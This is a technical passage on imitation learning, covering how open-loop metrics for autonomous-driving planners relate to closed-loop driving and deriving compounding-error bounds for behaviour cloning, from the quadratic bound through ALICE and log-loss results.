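The PDM score still starts every plan from a state that a human driver reached. Codevilla and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping squared error as the metric and changing the recordings. Its correlation with driving success rose from 0.39 to 0.54 when they used recordings in which random disturbances had pushed the expert off course. Adding images from two side cameras, turned 30 degrees left and right, raised it to 0.77, a bigger improvement than any of their new metrics achieved. The extra images show roughly what a car sees when it points the wrong way, which an expert's forward-facing camera rarely records.

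In the NAVSIM study, shortening the closed-loop drives from 15 seconds to 4 raised the correlation for both metrics. This may be because planners drift further from the recorded states over time, but the shorter drives also match the 4 seconds that the PDM score covers.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add a second stage to NAVSIM to test planners away from the human's path. The planner first plans from a real recorded moment, and its 4-second path ends at some point $\hat x$. Software has already rendered camera views from positions around the place where the human was by then, up to 2 metres to either side and at various distances along the road. (Pomerleau shifted camera images in much the same way to train ALVINN.) The planner plans again from each view. If view $i$ starts at $x_i$ and the new plan scores $s_i$, the second-stage score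 is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - \hat x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Views close to where the planner was heading get the most weight, so the weighted set approximates the states the planner would have reached. The final score is the product of the two stages. For 83 planners, its correlation with closed-loop scores was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. The two-stage method needs about 13 plans per scene, while an 8-second closed-loop run needs 80.

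Those 83 planners received exact positions of the road and traffic instead of images. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues measured how the new states affected a network that drives from camera images. Under the same scoring rule, the network scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on artificial images of the same scenes and 44.2 on artificial images from the shifted positions. The artificial rendering therefore lowered the score by about 1 point, and moving to new states lowered it by a further 17 or so.

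Some of the 17 points arise because some of the shifted positions are harder for any planner, not because of what the network failed to learn. PDM-Closed uses rules and exact positions, so unfamiliar images can't affect it, but the share of its plans that stayed on the drivable area still fell from 98.8% to 90.6%. The network's share fell by a similar amount, from 79.5% to 70.2%. On safety margins, the network fell further than PDM-Closed, from 95.1% to 75.6% compared with 93.5% to 86.6%.

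### The action-copying shortcut

Spencer and colleagues describe a shortcut in which a network repeats the last action. If a driver switches between braking and not braking about once every 20 recorded moments, the shortcut is right 95% of the time on the recording. But if a network using it controlled the car and started out not braking, it would never brake. A network can learn a version of this shortcut whenever its inputs reveal what the car has just been doing.

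A planner can score well on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, without perceiving the road. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network that received the car's past path, speed and similar data, but no camera images or laser scans. It performed about as well as planners that did perceive the road, and it reduced the average distance from the human's path by about 20%. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that planners with cameras also rely mostly on the car's own motion when they have access to it. The paper attributes this to the simplicity of the scenes in nuScenes, about 75% of which consists of driving straight ahead.

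NAVSIM therefore excludes scenes in which holding speed and direction constant gave a good result. Removing them lowered a constant-speed planner's score from 79 to 22 and raised the human driver's from 91 to 95. On the remaining scenes, a network that received only the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command scored 65.6, while networks with cameras scored about 84. Harder scenes make the shortcut less rewarding, but all these scores come from recordings, so they don't show how a network that uses the shortcut would drive.

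Dauner and colleagues trained versions of PDM-Open with different inputs and gave each the same open-loop and closed-loop tests. For a version without the lane's centre line, adding two seconds of the car's past motion raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score from 51 to 38. In the recordings, the past motion comes from a competent human, but in closed loop it comes from the planner and includes any mistakes it has just made. When the network also received the centre line, adding past motion only raised the open-loop score from 85 to 86 and left the closed-loop score at 54. Relying on past motion therefore did more harm when the network had less other information. Dauner and colleagues suggest that PlanCNN may drive best among the learned planners because it doesn't receive the car's own motion.

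### Validation loss and robot controllers

Robot developers face the same problem when they choose between policies by validation loss, the average prediction error on demonstrations held back from training. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, shows that choosing by validation loss can favour the wrong controller settings even when every policy learns from the same expert states.

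Many robot arms don't carry out a policy's actions directly. The policy outputs a target position, and a controller pulls each joint towards it like a spring with a damper. Let $e$ be the joint's distance from the expert's path, $\xi$ the error in the policy's target, $m$ the joint's inertia, $K_p$ the stiffness of the spring and $K_d$ the damping. Near the expert's path,

$$m\ddot e = -K_p e - K_d \dot e + K_p \xi.$$

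The stiffness multiplies the policy's error in the last term, so a stiffer controller pulls harder towards a wrong target. If the errors are random and independent with intensity $\sigma^2$, the long-run variance of $e$ is $\sigma^2 K_p/(2K_d)$, which doubles when the stiffness doubles and halves when the damping doubles. Seo simulated one joint under four settings with identical policy errors, and the share of runs that strayed too far ranged from 1% to 75%.

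The next test used trained policies on a simulated arm that picks up a can. For each setting, Seo recalculated the target positions that would reproduce the expert's movements and trained three networks on them.

| Controller | Validation loss | Runs that strayed too far from the expert's path |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, high damping | 0.679 | 0% |
| Stiff, high damping | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Soft, low damping | 0.714 | 21.3% |
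| Stiff, low damping | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The setting with the lowest loss failed most often. Seo also measured prediction error near the states the policies visited in their own runs, but this didn't rank the settings correctly either, because the loss measures the size of an error, not its consequences. The performance difference lemma counts advantages rather than disagreements for the same reason. Multiplying the error by the arm's measured response to a small disturbance correctly identified the safest and the most fragile settings.

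Seo's bound on the failure rate therefore depends on the prediction error multiplied by how much the controller amplifies it. The bound assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which becomes less realistic as a policy drifts into unfamiliar states. "Failure" in the table also means leaving the expert's path, not dropping the can. But Seo reports that Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) found the same pattern for task success, where soft, heavily damped controllers succeeded more often despite a higher validation loss.

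These experiments compare controller settings, not successive checkpoints (saved versions) of one network during training. They show that the lowest loss can be the wrong criterion, but not how often selecting by it gives the wrong checkpoint.

### When better open-loop scores do mean better driving

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from the self-driving company Waymo, found that open-loop prediction error and closed-loop driving failures both fell as training compute increased. The researchers trained one architecture at increasing sizes, up to 118 million parameters, and tested the planners in 30-second simulated drives. They argue that earlier studies found a mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop performance because those studies compared planners that differed in architecture, size and training objective all at once.

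This is a good reason not to assume that the negative correlation on nuPlan holds generally. However, the Waymo result partly depends on how the researchers defined failure. A drive failed if the planner caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had, so the closed-loop score depends partly on resemblance to the human. The researchers also used closed-loop runs to adjust how assertively each planner drove, which a developer with only a log couldn't do.

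Scores for perception can be more reliable. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested 16 object detectors inside a complete driving system in CARLA, and every detection metric correlated highly with driving results. It calculated the detection scores on logs of the same drives, so each system was scored on states it had visited. This removes the roll-in mismatch and leaves only the question of whether the metric measures something useful for driving.

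### What newer benchmarks do

Current benchmarks differ in how much a planner's decisions affect its later inputs. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the original NAVSIM as open-loop because the planner acts only once. NAVSIM v2 uses the two-stage method of Cao and colleagues. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop and has 220 short routes in CARLA, where other traffic reacts to the car.

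*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for eight planners on the original NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The PDM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. Distance from the recorded path barely predicted the driving score. The paper reports a correlation of −0.36, but the seven planners in its table give −0.14. A perfect predictor would give −1.

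Even with a correlation of 0.90, some planners were in the wrong order. SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, since Bench2Drive penalises cars that go too slowly. That can't be the whole explanation, because two planners scored lower than SafeDrive for progress on NAVSIM but beat it on Bench2Drive. Chance may play a part, as repeated runs of the same planner on Bench2Drive can differ by about 5 points and SafeDrive was only 7 points behind fourth place.

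Closed-loop simulators can also misrepresent real driving. CARLA renders its images with a game engine, so they differ from real camera images. A newer simulator, AlpaSim, uses neural networks to render realistic sensor data while the planner drives. Cao and colleagues checked their scores only against a simulator and don't claim that the scores predict performance on real roads.

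## Compounding errors in behaviour cloning

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a linear predictor that learned to steer in a kart-racing video game from recordings of a person playing. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, so overfitting wasn't the problem. It still failed three or four times per lap, and more training data didn't fix this. Bagnell attributes the failures to cascading errors. One wrong turn leads to unfamiliar images, which make another wrong turn more likely.

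Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a learner errs at an average rate $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, its total cost over $H$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $H^2\varepsilon$. In ordinary supervised learning, $H$ predictions with the same error rate would contain only $H\varepsilon$ errors on average.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in a state drawn from $d_{\pi^*}^t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $H$ steps.

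Suppose the expert and the learner drive identical cars subject to the same random events, so that taking the same action in the same state leads both cars to the same next state. The cars stay together until the learner's first mistake, so that mistake happens in a state the expert has also reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $i$ is at most $\varepsilon_i$, so the probability that the learner has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$.

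If the learner has made no mistake by step $t$, both drivers pay the same cost there. Otherwise the learner pays at most 1 more than the expert. Adding up the steps gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i = \sum_{i=1}^{H}(H-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i \le H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\varepsilon_i = H^2\varepsilon.$$

The middle expression weights each mistake by the number of steps that remain, so early mistakes count most. Syed and Schapire give a shorter version of the proof in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. A run contains a mistake with probability at most $H\varepsilon$, and mistakes add at most $H$ to such a run's total cost.

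For learner A from the road-and-ditch example, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, so the bound is 100, which is useless because no run can have a cost above 100. The double sum in the middle gives a tighter bound of 50.5, and the true cost is 37.2.

### The same bound as a change of measure

The total variation bound on a policy's cost seemed to require running the learner, because the distance depends on the learner's own state distribution. But the error rate on the expert's states limits this distance:

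$$\mathrm{TV}(d_\pi^{t+1}, d_{\pi^*}^{t+1}) \le \mathrm{TV}(d_\pi^t, d_{\pi^*}^t) + \varepsilon_t.$$

The learner's and expert's state distributions at step $t+1$ can differ because they already differed at step $t$, or because the learner took a different action in a state the expert visits. The transition probabilities are the same for both, so they can't add to the distance between the distributions. The learner and expert start from the same distribution, so the distance at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_{t-1}$.

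The excess cost then splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi^t}[c_\pi] - \mathbb{E}_{d_{\pi^*}^t}[c_\pi]\right) + \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{d_{\pi^*}^t}[c_\pi - c_{\pi^*}].$$

The last sum compares the two policies' one-step costs on the expert's states and is at most $H\varepsilon$. The other sum comes entirely from the change in states. By the total variation bound, it is at most $\sum_t \sum_{i<t}\varepsilon_i$, which is $\frac{1}{2}H(H-1)\varepsilon$ if the error rate is the same at every step. For learner A, the score on the expert's states contributes 1 and the change in states contributes 36.2, which is below its bound of 49.5.

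Learner B, which always climbs out of the ditch, has the same error rate on the expert's states and therefore the same limit of 49.5, but the change in states adds only 0.97 to its cost. Any bound that uses only $\varepsilon$ and $H$ is the same for both learners.

The result also holds for a stochastic expert. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, replace the error rate with the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits. Their proof uses the chain of hybrid policies behind the mirror form of the performance difference lemma, where the expert acts first and the learner takes the remaining steps. The action can change at any of the $H$ steps, and each change can affect the cost of at most $H$ steps.

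### A learner that reaches the bound

A policy can do as badly as the bound allows. According to Ross and colleagues, the 2010 paper contains an example in which the learner's cost is exactly

$$J(\pi) = (1 - \varepsilon H)\,J(\pi^*) + H^2\varepsilon.$$

An example with one fork in the road produces this formula. Suppose the driver reaches the fork at the first step, and the wrong branch has a cost of 1 at every step, including the first, whatever the driver does later. The learner takes the wrong branch with probability $\varepsilon H$ and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. It can err at only one of the $H$ steps, so its average error rate on the expert's states is $\varepsilon$. An error has a total cost of $H$, so the expected cost of errors is $\varepsilon H \times H$. With 100 steps and an average error rate of 0.001, the learner takes the wrong branch 10% of the time, and its expected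 total cost is 10 if the expert's is 0.

Ross and colleagues also cite an earlier example by Matti Kääriäinen, where a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it sees the correct previous item, and in use it sees its own previous prediction. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

If each new error switches the output from right to wrong or back again, a program with a 1% error rate in training makes about 29 mistakes in 100 items, even though some errors cancel. For a small error rate $\varepsilon$, the number of mistakes again grows with the square of the number of items.

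### Error measured on the learner's own states

A different bound applies if $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate on the states it visits itself. In the performance difference lemma, the advantage is zero when the learner agrees with the expert. When it doesn't, the advantage is at most $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. Therefore

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\left[A_t^{\pi^*}(s,\pi)\right] \le u\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Pr_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\left[\pi(s)\ne\pi^*(s)\right] = uH\varepsilon.$$

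In the road-and-ditch example, $u = 2$. Learner B makes mistakes only on the road, so its error rate on its own states is at most 0.01. The bound is $2 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 2$, and the true cost is 1.97.

Learner A drives in the same world, with the same $u$, but it also errs at every step it spends in the ditch. Its error rate on its own states is 0.372, which makes the bound 74.5. The compounding now appears in this error rate, $\varepsilon$, which an engineer can measure only by running the learner and asking what the expert would have done. DAgger, a training method covered later, collects these expert labels.

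Papers sometimes confuse the two error rates. Spencer and colleagues, for example, state the $H^2\varepsilon$ theorem for "on-policy" error, although the theorem they cite measures error on the expert's states. With on-policy error, the bound $uH\varepsilon$ is at least as tight as $H^2\varepsilon$, since $u$ can't exceed $H$.

The next table lowers both learners' probability of slipping to 0.001 and varies the length of the task.

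| Steps, $H$ | Learner A's cost | $H^2\varepsilon$ on the expert's states | Learner B's cost | Limit on $uH\varepsilon$ for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 4.89 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1,000 | 1.997 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 100,000 | 19.98 | 20 |

As the run lengthens from 10 to 100 steps, A's cost rises 89-fold, close to the hundredfold rise of exact quadratic growth. In a run of 10,000 steps, A spends most of its time in the ditch, so its cost can't grow much faster than the length of the run. Quadratic growth therefore occurs only when runs are short compared with the time to the first mistake.

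### Recoverability

The quantity $u$ measures recoverability, and it depends on the task and the expert but not on how well the learner copies. On an empty road with wide lanes, a car that drifts half a metre can be back in position a step or two later, so $u$ is small however long the trip is. Ross and colleagues give a general condition for this, which is that the expert soon returns to roughly the states it would have visited anyway. If the effect of a mistake shrinks by a factor $e^{-\delta}$ at each step, the total effect is of order

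$$1 + e^{-\delta} + e^{-2\delta} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-e^{-\delta}}.$$

If half of the effect disappears at each step, this sum is 2.

If there is a cliff instead of a ditch, a car that goes over at the first step incurs a cost of 1 at each of the $H$ steps, even if the expert then takes over, so $u = H$. A learner that goes over with probability 0.01 per step has an expected cost of 37.2 over 100 steps, the same as learner A. Learner A could reduce its cost to 1.97 by learning to climb out of the ditch, but a car can't get back up the cliff, so the learner on the cliff road can reduce its cost only by making fewer mistakes on the road.

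Spencer and colleagues illustrate the same point with three small environments. Behaviour cloning can have an excess cost of order $H^2\varepsilon$ in all of them, even where the expert could undo any mistake in one step, because the learner may not have learned to do so. An interactive expert, who labels the states the learner visits, reduces the excess cost to order $kH\varepsilon$ when recovery takes $k$ steps. When recovery is impossible, the excess cost is of order $H^2\varepsilon$ even with an interactive expert.

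Bagnell suggests reading $H$ as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can cause trouble, rather than the number of decisions. Suppose a car makes a 10,000-step trip, but a mechanic puts it back on the road every 100 steps. The trip then amounts to 100 separate trips of 100 steps each, and the quadratic bound falls from $10^8\varepsilon$ to $10^6\varepsilon$.

### How many demonstrations cloning needs

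These bounds take $\varepsilon$ as given, which in practice depends on the number of demonstrations and the kind of expert that produced them. The papers in this part use rewards rather than costs, but when both are between 0 and 1 at each step, the reward a learner loses equals its excess cost.

Syed and Schapire study a learner that always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, while the expert may choose at random. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, this learner's error rate there is at least one half, even if both sides are equally safe. They prove that, for any expert, an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ at every step leads to an excess cost of at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,H^2$.

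The square root comes from splitting the expert's states into two groups. For any threshold $\varepsilon_1$, the expert takes the learner's action with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_1$ in all but a fraction $\varepsilon/\varepsilon_1$ of the expert's states. The states where the two nearly agree add at most $\varepsilon_1 H^2$ to the cost, and the remaining states add at most $(\varepsilon/\varepsilon_1)H^2$. The sum of these two bounds is smallest when $\varepsilon_1 = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

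If the expert is close to optimal, the excess is at most $4\varepsilon H^3$ plus the expert's own distance from optimal. Despite the extra factor of $H$, $4\varepsilon H^3$ is smaller than the bound for an arbitrary expert when $\varepsilon < 1/(4H^2)$. At $\varepsilon = 1/(4H^2)$ both equal $H$, and above that error rate neither bound is informative. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a million, the bounds are 20 for an arbitrary expert and 4 for an optimal one.

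Rajaraman and colleagues calculate the error rate itself, for problems with a finite set $S$ of states. Their learner keeps a separate policy for every step. If any of the $N$ demonstrations visited a state at step $t$, the learner copies the expert's action there, and otherwise it guesses. With a deterministic expert, it can err only in states missing from the data. A state that the expert visits with probability $p$ at step $t$ is missing with probability $(1-p)^N$, so its expected contribution to the error rate is at most $p(1-p)^N$. This never exceeds $4/(9N)$, whatever $p$ is. Summing over states gives an expected error rate of at most $4|S|/(9N)$, and the quadratic bound turns this into

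$$\mathbb{E}[J(\pi)] - J(\pi^*) \le \frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{|S|H^2}{N}.$$

With 50 states and 100 steps, about 222,000 demonstrations are enough to keep the expected excess below 1. A task twice as long needs four times as many.

This rate hardly changes when the expert acts randomly, as long as the learner may too. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this without requiring accurate estimates of the expert's action probabilities in every state, which would take far more data. In each state that appears in the data, their learner takes each action as often as the expert did there, and its estimation errors average out over possible datasets. The expected loss therefore comes only from unseen states, and the bound grows by a factor of $\log N$.

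The fork example doesn't rule out a cleverer algorithm doing better, because a single demonstration would show which branch to take. Rajaraman and colleagues make the same point about the 2010 paper's example, which behaviour cloning solves perfectly after one expert run. Such examples prove that a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ can perform very badly, but not that learning from data will produce such a policy.

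They therefore construct an environment that is hard for every algorithm. In all states but one, the expert's action leads to a fresh random state, and any other action leads to a dead end where the agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. Most states are rare. Each appears with probability $1/(N+1)$ at every step, so it has about a 37% chance of being missing from the $N$ demonstrations at any given step. The expert's action in one state at one step carries no information about its action in any other state or at any other step, so a learner that meets a missing state has to guess, and a wrong guess leads to the dead end.

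The expected excess in this environment is at least of order $|S|H^2/N$, or of order $H$ if $N$ is small. For 50 states, two actions, 100 steps and 222,000 demonstrations, the proof gives a minimum of about 0.1, a tenth of the upper bound. Querying the expert during $N$ runs doesn't improve the rate, because a learner that leaves the expert's path lands in the dead end, where it has nothing useful to ask. This is consistent with the $uH\varepsilon$ bound because $u$ is of order $H$ here.

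The lower bound depends on having a separate policy for each step. If the expert uses the same policy at every step, the learner can apply what it learns from a state at step 3 to step 80, and training with log loss can avoid the quadratic rate.

### What knowing the dynamics buys

In the hard environment, a learner that has gone wrong can't get back. In others it could, if it knew where its actions would lead. Rajaraman and colleagues give the learner the exact transition probabilities as well as the demonstrations from a deterministic expert. Their algorithm, Mimic-MD, splits the demonstrations into two halves. In states that appear in the first half it copies the expert. For the other states it uses the second half to estimate where the expert goes after passing through unfamiliar territory, and picks actions that would reproduce those frequencies. Up to a constant, the expected excess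 is at most

$$\min\left\{H\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}},\ \frac{|S|H^{3/2}}{N}\right\}.$$

The second term is smaller than the first once $N$ exceeds $|S|H$. It improves on cloning by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, so a 100-step task needs about a tenth as many demonstrations, ignoring constants.

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, show that $H^{3/2}$ is the best possible dependence on the horizon when there are at least three states. With only two states it improves to $H$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also show that Mimic-MD can run in polynomial time. They explain the improvement by the learner's ability to recover from mistakes when it knows the dynamics. It can plan a way back, so a mistake at step 10 need not still cause losses at step 90, whereas a learner without the dynamics accumulates a chance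 of about $|S|/N$ of going wrong at every step.

Knowing that the expert is optimal can help further, but only if the learner also knows the dynamics. In that case, for any three-state problem where all the reward comes at the last step, there is an algorithm whose excess is of order $1/N$, again ignoring logarithmic factors, however long the task is. If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, the worst case stays at $|S|H^2/N$ even when the expert is optimal.

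Engineers rarely know the exact transition probabilities of a real road, but a good simulator can approximate them. Some popular methods, such as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), already let the learner practise in the environment or a simulator without further help from the expert. According to the 2021 paper, Xu and colleagues found that GAIL's error grows linearly rather than quadratically with the effective horizon, but shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ instead of $1/N$.

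### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues ask when behaviour cloning is good enough, when a simulator would fix its errors, and when fixing them requires an interactive expert. They assume unlimited data, so the remaining errors come from the limits of the policy class or from states the expert never visits.

In the "easy" regime, where the policy class contains the expert, enough data drives both $\varepsilon$ and $H^2\varepsilon$ to zero. Spencer and colleagues found that standard benchmarks fall into this regime. With 25 expert runs, cloning matched the expert's score of 500 on the pole-balancing task CartPole and scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on a simulated two-legged walker. It did noticeably worse on a four-legged robot (3,353 against 4,186), though both scores varied a lot between runs. They attribute weak cloning results in some earlier papers to poor optimisation or too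 small a network. The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues shows that the easy regime can still require a great many demonstrations, since their learner could represent the expert exactly.

In the "hard" regime, the policy class doesn't contain the expert, and the learner reaches states the expert never visits, so the ratio of the learner's state density to the expert's is infinite there. The demonstrations contain no information about how to recover from those states, so learning to recover requires asking the expert.

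Spencer and colleagues call the regime between these the "Goldilocks" regime. The policy class still doesn't contain the expert, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner does, and the density ratio is at most some finite $C$. Cloning can fail here because it makes the wrong compromise. Suppose gusts of wind blow any car off the road with probability 0.001 per step, and the expert always climbs out of the ditch. The only available policies are learner D, which errs on 0.5% of road states but always climbs out, and learner E, which errs on 0.3% of road states but never climbs out. Leaving the road costs 1 whatever the cause, and each step that starts in the ditch costs 1 as before.

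| | Learner D | Learner E |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the expert's states | 0.50% | 0.40% |
| Error rate on E's states | 0.41% | 17.7% |
| Error rate on D's states | 0.50% | 0.89% |
| Total cost over 100 steps | 1.19 | 17.8 |

Cloning picks E because the expert is in the ditch for only a tenth of a percent of its steps. The demonstrations do contain examples of climbing out, though, and the learner only needs to give them more weight. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), runs the current learner in a simulator to see which states it visits. It then weights each recorded expert state by the estimated density ratio and retrains, without querying the expert again. E spends 17% of its run in the ditch, so the ditch examples get a weight of about 176, and D becomes the better choice. D is still the better choice when ALICE recalculates the weights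 from the states D visits.

The guarantee for this version of ALICE is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uH(\varepsilon + \gamma),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the weighted error and $\gamma$ the average absolute error in the estimated ratios. The paper leaves out the absolute value, but the result fails without it. True ratios average 1 over the expert's states, so giving every state a weight of 1, which is plain cloning, would count as a perfect estimate.

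Unlike Spencer and colleagues' bound for plain cloning in this regime, $\min(HCu\varepsilon, H^2\varepsilon)$, the new bound doesn't contain $C$. Part of that improvement comes from a change in what $\varepsilon$ means. It is now the weighted error, and a policy class with a low error on the expert's states may have no policy with an equally low weighted error. Without D, no weighting could make E climb out.

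Another version of the method compares the states that follow the learner's actions with the states the expert reaches at the same step. It doesn't need a bounded density ratio, but the learner must be able to return to the expert's distribution within a single step, a requirement Spencer and colleagues call "often very strong". If recovery takes longer, the excess can again grow as $H^2\varepsilon$.

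They suspect that many real tasks belong to the Goldilocks regime, but their experiments don't test this. Cloning did so well on the benchmarks that ALICE had almost no room to improve on it.

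## When errors do not compound, and when they grow exponentially

Theorists used to combine the bound $H^2\varepsilon$ with a separate estimate of the error rate $\varepsilon$ and conclude that the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs grows with the square of the horizon $H$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster et al., 2024) proved that this calculation can overstate the performance gap between the learner and the expert by a factor of $H$. The result assumes that the policy class contains the expert, that the same policy applies at every step of the task, and that the learner can match the expert's actions exactly. Without the last assumption, errors can grow exponentially.

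### Counting runs instead of steps

The result concerns behaviour cloning with log loss, the standard loss for training language models. Given $n$ recorded runs, the learner picks

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}.$$

Log loss heavily penalizes a policy wherever it gave a low probability to the expert's action. Since the transition probabilities don't depend on $\pi$, minimizing total log loss is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the whole recorded runs.

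Let $P_\pi$ be the distribution over whole runs when $\pi$ acts. For a finite class $\Pi$ that contains the expert, standard results on maximum likelihood give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi^*}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon doesn't appear on the right-hand side. To turn this distance into a cost, let $R$ be the range of a run's total cost. With one-step costs between 0 and 1, $R$ can be as large as $H$, but it is 1 if only success or failure at the end counts. Foster and colleagues prove (in terms of rewards) that for a deterministic expert

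$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le 4R\, D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi^*}).$$

The excess cost is then of order $R\log|\Pi|/n$. If $\log|\Pi|$ stays fixed, the excess grows in proportion to $H$ when every step has a cost, and doesn't grow with $H$ when $R = 1$.

The proof uses a measure of disagreement between two policies. Let $\pi$ drive, and let $\pi'$ also choose an action in every state without carrying it out. Write $m(\pi,\pi')$ for the probability that the two choices differ at least once during the run. Since only runs with a disagreement can make a difference to the cost, and the difference is at most $R$, the learner's excess cost is at most $R\,m(\pi^*,\hat\pi)$. The probability of a run without any disagreement is

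$$1 - m(\pi,\pi') = \sum_{\text{runs}} P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{H-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Exchanging $\pi$ and $\pi'$ leaves this formula unchanged, so $m(\hat\pi,\pi^*) = m(\pi^*,\hat\pi)$. This symmetry lets us replace the learner's states with the expert's without adding a factor of $H$. The last step shows that $m$ is at most $4D_H^2$ when the expert is deterministic.

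Learner A slips off the road with probability 0.01 per step and never gets out of the ditch. Over 100 steps, the probability that it makes at least one mistake is $1 - 0.99^{100} = 63.4\%$, whether A drives or the expert drives and A only proposes actions. The probability is the same even though the two state distributions differ so much, because A's first mistake always happens on the road, where the expert also goes. Later mistakes depend on who is driving, so A averages 37.2 mistakes per run on its own states and 1 on the expert's.

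### Where the factor of H went

For any particular policy, the new bound is hardly better than the old one. If learner A slips with probability 0.0001 per step, the new bound is $R\,m = 0.995$ and the old one is $H^2\varepsilon = 1$, while the true cost is 0.50. The new bound improves on the old one by giving a stronger guarantee for a given number of demonstrations.

This is easiest to see when every policy in the class is deterministic. Suppose a candidate policy disagrees with the expert somewhere in a fraction $m$ of the expert's runs. The chance that it matches all $n$ recorded runs is $(1-m)^n$, which is at most $e^{-mn}$. With $|\Pi|$ candidates, the chance that at least one with $m > \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ matches all of them is at most $\delta$. The expert is in the class, so at least one candidate matches every run, and a learner that picks any such candidate has $m \le \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$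 with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The older analysis put the same limit on $\varepsilon$, the error rate per step, and then multiplied by $H$, because $m$ can be as large as $H\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ can't reach that limit while $m$ equals $H\varepsilon$. If a policy makes only one mistake in each bad run, then $m = H\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most $1/H$ of that limit. If $\varepsilon$ is at the limit, the mistakes must be bunched together in a few runs, and $m$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, 100 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit on $m$ is 0.0099 and the excess cost is at most 0.99, compared with 99 under the older analysis.

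This version of the argument only counts errors, so it doesn't need log loss, but it requires zero training error. If some error remains after training, the excess cost can be $RH$ times the remainder for a learner that counts errors, but only about $R$ times the remainder for log loss. Part of this difference arises because Foster and colleagues measure the first remainder as an average per step and the second as a total per run. A small excess in log loss at every step adds up to $H$ times as much over the run, which brings back the factor of $H$. Log loss also works for experts that act at random, which is a clearer advantage.

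### Experts that act at random

A stochastic expert can disagree with itself, so $m$ is no longer useful. Foster and colleagues instead apply the Hellinger lemma to the advantages added up along a run. Omitting constants and the dependence on $\delta$, they show that

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{R\log n\,\log|\Pi|}{n}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[A_t^{\pi^*}(s,a)^2\right].$$

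The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect the total cost. It is zero for a deterministic expert and at most $R^2$ for any expert. In the worst case with one-step costs, the excess is of order $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, so the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed accuracy again grows as $H^2$.

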